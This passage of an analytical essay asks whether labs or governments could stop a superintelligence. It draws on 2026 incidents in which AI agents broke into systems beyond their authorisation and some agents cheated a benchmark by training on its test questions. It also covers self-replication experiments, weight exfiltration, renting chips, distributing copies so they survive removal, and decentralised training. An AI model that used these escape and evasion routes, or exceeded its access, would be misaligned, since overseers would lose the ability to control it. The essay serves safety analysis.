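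The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. The government treats letting a foreign national use a controlled model as an export, even if that person lives in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Even checking every account holder's nationality might not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company's foreign staff might use a model indirectly, through internal tools that send requests to the model's API.

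Because Anthropic still had the weights, it could put the models back into service within weeks. Meanwhile, it trained a new safety filter for Fable 5, and researchers at a Commerce Department centre tested the old and new safeguards. Someone was therefore presumably running the model while the public could not use it. A superintelligence withdrawn in the same way could keep running inside the lab until the lab also stopped using it.

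*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". About 100 American organisations regained access. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable 5 because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, report serious failures of its safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint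 research, and work towards a common industry standard. It didn't specify which of these commitments the government had required. In more than 99% of cases, the new filter blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

The company withdrew the product just over three days after launching it, which is quick for something it wanted to keep selling. Outsiders took at most two days to find the problem, and officials took about one to issue the order. The fourth premise therefore does not require a willing lab if a government can compel one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", so a lab that went to court might have delayed the withdrawal much longer.

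The danger may also have been slight. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its small model Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was wildly disproportionate. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast officials and a lab can withdraw a model than of how well they judge when to do it. A few damaging false alarms could make both more hesitant next time.

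Anthropic runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, so Amazon could have acted as an operator itself. As far as anyone has reported, it did not. It told Anthropic, then the government, and left the shutdown to them.

### How long it takes to notice

Fable 5 was a public product that outside researchers were trying to break. Far fewer people watch an internal model, and some of the longest delays of 2026 involved internal models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which labs release models and too little on how labs deploy them.

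On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

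OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon. The delays were:

Break-in to discovery by OpenAI: up to 54 days  
Discovery to email: at least 29 days  
Email to reading: about 1.5 days  
Total: 84 days

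It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

Only the first delay directly affected OpenAI's ability to stop the agent, and the test had probably finished long before the company noticed. The later delays prevented Services Australia from fixing the portal sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

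Kwon agreed that the victim, Services Australia, might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted a search of old records covering billions of test and training runs. That search involves about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, uses around 7,000 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

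In a similar case, Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that a misunderstanding had left open to the outside world, Semafor reported. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and the tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic therefore took at most four months to notice the breaches, and it may have discovered them well before it disclosed them.

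OpenAI has since tried to shorten the first two steps. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledges that it used to monitor mainly the internal use of its leading models and their reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

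OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff began stopping the agents five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July.

The new rule also means that when staff are unsure about a run, the default is to stop it rather than continue, unless someone makes a case for continuing. The monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers.

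These targets help only if the monitoring works, because the first 30 minutes begin only when it detects something. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

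### Pauses and a cancelled release

Labs sometimes stop their own systems without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When staff tried it internally, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The same day, the company shut down a service used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

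On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and because a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal safety policy that had committed the company to pausing development at that level. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

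OpenAI continued some research and training during the pause and kept all its customer products running, according to *Pacing our model development*. Its later post *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests that month and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

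OpenAI went further in September. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Of the year's voluntary pauses, this one came closest to a lab cutting off its own use of its best models. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed work on 1 October, after 11 days. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

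Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said that it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Testing before release let the company find the problem before any customer could use the model. But the model had to run inside OpenAI to be tested, so the same tests could come too late for a system that was dangerous from the start.

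On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The July and September decisions mostly came after something had already gone wrong. The August decision was partly different, because OpenAI had decided in advance what it would do if a model reached a certain level. A rule like that can save a great deal of time, since staff only have to decide whether the model has reached the level, not whether a pause is justified. Its value depends on whether the company keeps to it when a pause becomes expensive.

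### Commercial reasons not to stop

The labs' voluntary pauses affected training, internal work and models they had not yet released. Anthropic withdrew a model already on sale to the public only when the government ordered it to. Money may partly explain the difference, because withdrawing a product immediately reduces a company's revenue and disrupts the work of customers who rely on it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the company had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public. Herrera and Nolan call the export controls an "existential threat" to the company. But Anthropic could still sell its other models, which would limit the loss. A lab that earned most of its income from one superintelligence would have no comparable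 substitute to sell.

Financial pressure can also favour a shutdown. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) argues that open hostility with the Trump administration, or investors' fear that officials might turn off Anthropic's models again, could have obstructed the company's share sale. A company in that position has good reason to satisfy the government, even if it thinks the government is wrong.

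Amazon reported the flaw even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and pledged up to $20 billion more, subject to commercial milestones, and Anthropic had committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. This is some evidence that a supplier with a stake in a lab won't always protect it. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic for business customers, and reporting a flaw costs much less than cutting off a customer that has promised to spend $100 billion.

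Competition gives labs another reason to continue. If one lab pauses and the others don't, it loses ground without making the others' systems any safer. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is therefore weakest in a close race, when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

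OpenAI has made some sacrifices for safety. It says its new security measures have brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of its computing power used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". But OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. Pauses of 11 days and two weeks, during which customers kept paying, are weak evidence that a lab would shut down its most valuable system for good.

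### Systems that did not resist

There is no public evidence that the systems in any of these cases opposed being stopped. Anthropic's managers objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5, but the model did nothing to prevent it. OpenAI's agents broke through restrictions to complete their tasks, not to stop staff from ending their runs.

A system that did oppose a shutdown could change every part of the timing condition. It could make itself harder to notice by behaving well whenever it expected someone to check, slow the decision by giving staff plausible reasons to wait, and leave the operator less time by preparing to run elsewhere before anyone became suspicious. The 4 hours and 38 minutes it took to withdraw Fable 5 is therefore a poor forecast of how long it would take to stop a superintelligence. And if the year's incidents were mainly human failures of containment, as Woodward and Rogoyski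 argue, they are weak evidence about a system that deliberately worked to defeat its isolation.

The failures are more informative than the successes, though. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia, and the published accounts don't suggest that the agent was trying to hide. With the same monitoring, a system that was trying to hide would probably have gone unnoticed for at least as long. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, so the figure may no longer apply, but it shows that a leading lab could be slow to detect even an agent that apparently wasn't hiding.

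Much of the delay also came from people disputing the evidence, checking facts before telling anyone, and sending an urgent warning to an inbox that staff checked once a day. These delays did not depend on the system's goals, so they would occur with a hostile system too, and companies can reduce them without knowing anything about superintelligence.

Most important, an operator might have a chance to act before a system was both able and inclined to resist. Earlier versions could show milder warning signs, and a lab that stopped to investigate them might never face such a system. The events of 2026 are direct evidence of how labs treat these warnings, and OpenAI's response improved. In June its staff let a test continue despite an alert, but in September the company stopped its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access.

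## Running a model on computers outside the lab

Even an operator that acts in time can stop only the copies on its own machines. The argument's fifth premise is that a superintelligence could not get enough compute elsewhere. For running dependence, this premise is false if even one working copy can run on machines the lab doesn't control.

Open-weight models already run on computers outside the labs that developed them. Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3 without the permission or knowledge of its developer, Moonshot AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it, ban users or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Many people choose open models because no supplier can change or discontinue a model they run themselves.

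If a lab published the weights of a superintelligence, the fifth premise would therefore be false as applied to running the system, unless the system needed far more chips than K3 does.

### How far open models lag behind

Even if a lab keeps its superintelligence closed, another developer might later publish the weights of a comparable model. How much later depends on the lag between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days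 behind.

Most other estimates of the lag are between three and eight months. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks models could complete. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which matters for a system that might have to break into other computers. AISI measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

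Open models probably lag further behind the labs' best internal models than behind their released ones, since, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. Their developers have lost access to some rented chips, and American labs have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

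If the lag stayed between three and nine months, other people could run something similar about that long after a lab shut down its superintelligence. The shutdown would still have worked on the lab's own system, because a rival's open model is a different system with different training.

Past lags may be a poor guide to superintelligence. A superintelligence could speed up its own lab's research so much that nobody else caught up, or a government could ban publishing the weights of such a system. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

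### What a closed model would need

For a copy of a closed model to keep running where neither the lab nor its cloud providers could stop it, four things would have to happen:

1. The weights leave the lab's control.
2. Suitable chips are available.
3. Someone pays for the chips or is deceived into providing them.
4. Nobody finds the copy and shuts it down.

The first is probably the hardest today. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently left their weights at OpenAI. The weights of a leading model also make a very large file. If a closed model were the size of K3, sending its 1.56 terabytes over a connection that carries a billion bits a second would take about three and a half hours:

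1.56 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

If the lab limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take two weeks, giving the lab that long to notice it. But the limit would have to hold against a system that might be better at computer security than the people who set it.

People could also steal the weights, and state hackers could probably get past a cloud provider's ordinary defences. A state that stole a superintelligence's weights would probably have its own chips and money, and would protect the copy rather than shut it down, so the theft would meet all four conditions. The copy would then depend on the state that ran it instead of on the lab.

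### Tests of copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could take over a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model on it without human help. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model behind the agent | Model it installed | Successful runs | Rate |
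|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

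The Qwen models could copy their own files because they are open-weight. The Claude and GPT models' weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, so those models installed an open model instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another developer's model. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and if those runs count as failures, its rate falls from 33% to 15%. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 22% to 47% for the smaller Qwen model and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Even so, the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is far too large to be due to chance.

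In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started on a server in Canada and copied itself to the United States. The American copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

An earlier paper by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues note that those systems already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so they did not have to break in. Writing the copying software from scratch seems to be harder for small models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), five of nine flagship models wrote a program that made working copies of itself, which then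 made copies of their own. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also did this, but none of the 18 compressed models the researchers ran on their own machines did.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested a self-spreading program that ran on an open-weight model and didn't use any company's API. On average, the program reached 61.8% of an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines.

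The best models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The tests cover separate parts of the job, such as obtaining computing power, and often use simulated versions of payment companies and cloud providers. AISI explains that a model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate on its own, but that passing them all would not guarantee that it could. The rise therefore suggests that an obstacle to replication is disappearing, but it doesn't show that 60% of real attempts would succeed.

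### Instructions, defences and size

The agents in these experiments copied models because researchers told them to. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously when it published its results. Other researchers have observed such attempts under unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%.

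This is some reassurance about what current models will do unprompted. But the fifth premise concerns what a system could do, and people may instruct one to copy itself. Air and colleagues expect criminals and groups aligned with governments to want agents that copy themselves. Such a group could try this with an open model without anyone's permission.

Two leading labs have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. Models are still getting better at it, which makes both changes harder to defend.

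A more serious objection is that the target servers were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defensive layers a company would normally have, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. AISI also judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources.

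Weak defences don't explain most of the recent improvement, though. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a working copy running in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy running in 29. Almost all the progress was in installing and running the model once the agent was inside, which is also routine work for an authorised engineer. Stronger outer defences would not have made that part harder, although a company that monitored its servers might have interrupted it. AISI also made its judgement before the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got past defences that nobody had weakened for a test. No one has reported that the agents installed a model there.

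The copied models were also small. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model runs on one older Nvidia chip, an A100, and the larger model's file is about 119 gigabytes. K3's file is 13 times that size, so many fewer servers could hold it. A superintelligence might be larger still. If it needed hundreds of chips with fast connections between them, only a limited number of sites could run it, and their owners would be much more likely to notice it.

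A superintelligence's size would make it hard to run outside the lab only as long as that level of ability required a large model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched the leading models' performance within a year. Air and colleagues add that a capable system might train a smaller model to imitate it, or settle for a different model. Opus 4.6 installed a different model, Qwen, though on the researchers' instructions. A superintelligence that left a weaker model running elsewhere would not itself escape a shutdown, but the weaker model could continue some of its work.

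### Money and chips

A system that rented computers would not need to break into any. In November 2024, METR analysed the threat from AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and argued that neither money nor chips would be a decisive barrier. That is true only if an agent can earn at least as much as its chips cost and someone is willing to provide them.

Chips are cheap at present compared with skilled people. In May 2026, according to Air and colleagues, an A100 cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and two H100s cost $5 to $8. If the 16 H200s that can run K3 cost the same per chip as H100s, the yearly bill would be:

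16 chips × $2.50 to $4 an hour × 8,760 hours ≈ $350,000 to $560,000

H200s are newer and probably cost more. If they served 50 slow agents, as the user's test of K3 suggested they could, each agent would have to bring in roughly $7,000 to $11,000 a year, a small fraction of a software engineer's salary. Some open models are cheaper still. AISI estimated that a long hacking test that cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with one open model and $1.19 with another, at the developers' advertised prices. At today's prices, METR's argument about money looks sound for any system that can do useful work and get paid for it.

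Prices could rise steeply if AI systems became much more capable. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 467* reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if an H100 could run an AI system as good as a human software engineer, companies should be willing to pay over $250,000 a year for it, about 15 times the current price. At $250,000 per chip, the same 16 chips would cost $4 million a year, or $80,000 for each of the 50 agents.

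A system without an owner would then be bidding for computing power against companies that run equally capable systems legally. It would probably earn less, because it could not openly sign contracts or pass an identity check. Patel's argument therefore weakens METR's, but mainly for a system that needs many copies. A superintelligence that needed only one copy might well raise $4 million a year, and a person or company that wanted its help might knowingly pay the bill. Patel also expects the high prices to be temporary, because automation should eventually make chips cheaper to produce.

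The supply of chips has also changed, but the shortage and the American export rule of November mainly affect large customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that tighter American controls on renting chips to Chinese companies have even left data centres in Asia with spare capacity. A buyer would struggle to get a large share of the world's chips, but not to get 16. METR's conclusion still holds for running a few copies of a model the size of K3.

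### Keeping a copy running

A copy outside the lab would depend on the owner of its new machines instead of the lab, because the owner could switch it off. If there were only one copy, its position might be worse than before, because the new owner would have no commercial reason to keep it once they learned what it was.

Several copies on different owners' machines would be much harder to stop. Suppose that each host has a 90% chance of finding and removing its copy within a month, and that there are 20 copies. If the hosts' chances are independent, the chance that they remove every copy is:

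0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

So at least one copy would survive the month 88% of the time, even though each host was very likely to remove its copy. The assumption of independence may be too favourable to the system. If the copies all behaved alike, the first host to find one could tell the others what to look for, and they would be much more likely to remove them all. The lab could help, since it would know the model better than anyone. But the hosts would have to receive the warning, believe it and act on it, and some might be in countries that did not cooperate.

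A system could also copy itself before anyone detected the intrusion. In the Palisade experiments, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Real copying would be slower than in the experiments, because the system would first have to find suitable machines, and a larger model would take longer to move. Even if copying took 100 times as long, it would still finish well within the ten days.

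The lab's power to stop a closed model therefore depends mostly on keeping the weights inside the lab. Once they are out, the other barriers offer little protection against a system that runs on a few chips, but much more against one that needs a large data centre.

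## Growing more capable outside the lab

A copy of a superintelligence could survive on someone else's machines and still fall far behind the lab's systems. If the copy had 16 chips and the lab had 200,000, the lab could train a stronger system within months and perhaps use it to search for the copy. For growth dependence, the fifth premise is false only if a system outside the lab could get enough compute to train a better successor or run many more copies of itself.

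A system outside the lab would also face a tradeoff between surviving and growing. Copies scattered across many owners' machines are hard to remove, but training works best on chips packed into one building, where the owner can notice the training and cut the power. The faster the chips need to exchange data, the more growth a scattered system would have to give up.

### Why training needs fast connections

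The simplest way to divide up training is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own part of a batch of text. Each group calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then exchange these changes to make all the copies identical before the next batch begins, so every group has to wait for the slowest.

This works inside a data centre, but not over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and assumes connections that upload 60 million bits a second. If each change takes 32 bits, and each group has to send and receive a full set, one exchange takes:

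2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023, called DiLoCo, that exchanges updates much less often. Every group starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for up to 500 batches. Group *m* then has its own weights, θₘ. If there are *M* groups, the average difference is:

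Δ = Σ(θ − θₘ) ÷ *M*

Software updates the shared weights using Δ and, to some extent, the direction of earlier updates. Every group then starts again from the result. Exchanging data once every 500 batches would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each change in four bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. Developers can save more time by sending only the largest changes and letting the chips keep computing while the data travels.

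However, the groups' models drift apart between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, eight participants and connections of 100 million bits a second. When the participants exchanged updates every 100 batches, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 batches raised this to 85%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from about 19 to 28. At 500 batches, perplexity was about 23. DiLoCo's developers had found only a small loss of quality at that interval, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

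Adding participants also wastes compute. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes a newer version of the method that copes with unreliable machines. Each group trains at its own speed, and a central program combines the updates once enough groups have sent theirs. The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each broke down about once a year, so one failed about every 13 seconds. The chips did 40% of the useful work they could have done when they ran as a single tightly linked cluster, and 86% when they were divided into 16 independent groups. This method could help a system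 running on scattered, unreliable machines, but it could also help any company with millions of chips.

### The largest training runs over the internet

Several organisations have trained models this way and published what they did. The table compares the compute used in three runs with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations assumed earlier for a leading 2025 model, counting six operations per parameter per token.

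| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Operations | A leading run used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times as many |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive of the three, a training run that anyone with suitable chips could join without permission. At least 70 participants joined, and about 17 contributed to a typical round. A scoring program checked whether their updates improved the model and selected the best ones. The participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so each round needed only 70 seconds of communication for 20 minutes of computing. The finished model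 scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B.

However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B did worse than it on some other tests. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that the run demonstrates that distributed training can build non-trivial models, though they are far from the frontier. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on roughly 1,500 of its own chips, using about four times as much compute as the Covenant run.

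Orion-100B had more parameters but barely any training. Its developers divided the model into 16 stages and put each on a different chip, so no participant had to hold the whole model. The chips passed intermediate results to one another, compressed from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. The team stopped after two days to save money. At the average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, matching Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four years. The chips were also in five American data centres rather than in people's homes.

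Other announcements call for the same caution. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that a 176-billion-parameter model was trained in a demonstration across four machines or clusters connected by the internet, but a large model trained on little text is no more useful than a small one. After Covenant's developers left the network that had hosted their run, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model more than ten times as large as Covenant's. By August, the network had instead produced a 10-billion-parameter model through a 70-day competition, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. A model card by the user greyAll, *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, presents a larger successor whose weights were still random numbers.

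At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest internet runs at the time used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so another 20-fold rise would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Covenant used a twentieth of that. Frontier runs have probably grown since 2025, which would make the gap more than 1,000-fold.

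Training over the internet could reach a much larger scale than developers have achieved so far. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to biologists, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A training network with $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin has, might manage 3 × 10²⁷. But Bitcoin's participants earn something they can sell, and a network training an unauthorised superintelligence would have to attract as many people without their governments noticing. Epoch AI thinks slow connections are unlikely to be the main obstacle, but it expects internet training to stay behind the frontier this decade because its organisers won't gather enough chips.

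### Improving an existing model

A system outside the lab might not have to train a successor from scratch, because it could improve an open-weight model or its own weights. Nous Research trained a version of its Hermes 4.3 model on 24 groups of machines connected by the internet. It reports that training was as fast as in a data centre and that this version did better than a conventionally trained one.

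Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines particularly well because much of the work is running the model on practice tasks. The machines doing this can use slightly outdated weights, so they don't have to wait for every update. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 800 machines or clusters ran these tasks, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. But its developer, Prime Intellect, returned to a centralised set-up for the larger INTELLECT-3.

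AI agents can already do some of this work without help. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which agents had ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a small model. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. A superintelligence would presumably do better than the human developers. But the models in this test had four billion parameters or fewer, and even a very skilled engineer would need far more chips to improve a frontier model.

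A system might also decide against building a successor. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* raises the possibility that an escaped system would consider this too risky because, like human developers now, it could not be sure that the new system would share its goals. That would be a reason to make more copies of itself instead, which takes chips but no training.

### Algorithms, money and patrons

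Better algorithms are the one resource that an operator could not withhold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a 1,000-fold gap in compute would take about ten halvings to close, so a group with Covenant's resources could train something like a leading model of 2025 after almost seven years. A superintelligence might find the improvements much faster. The lab could normally use better algorithms too, and would have more chips to test them on. But if it had shut down its own copies of the superintelligence, its human researchers would be competing with a far better researcher, and the outside system could close some of the gap without more chips.

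Lawful income would help less than it does with running a few copies. At the rental prices quoted earlier, $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour, one frontier training run would cost:

200,000 chips × 72 days × 24 hours × $2.50 to $4 ≈ $860 million to $1.4 billion

A successful company could afford that, but an order this large also takes a legal identity that suppliers trust.

A company or a state could provide both. It might want the system's help to overtake a competitor, make money or win a war, and if it already owned a large data centre, the system would not need to rent one. Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, could carry out the assumed training run in about six months. This is the most plausible way for a system to keep growing more capable outside the lab, because a backer with enough chips removes most of the other obstacles.

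However, a patron would replace the lab as the system's operator, which benefits the system only if the patron is less willing or less able to stop it. That could easily be true of a government that saw the system as its best hope in a military rivalry.

Individuals could help in smaller ways, by signing contracts, housing machines or replacing broken parts. But few people own enough chips to matter for training, and anyone who knows about the system might report it. Allies at a large operator could do much more for it than thousands of sympathisers with home computers.

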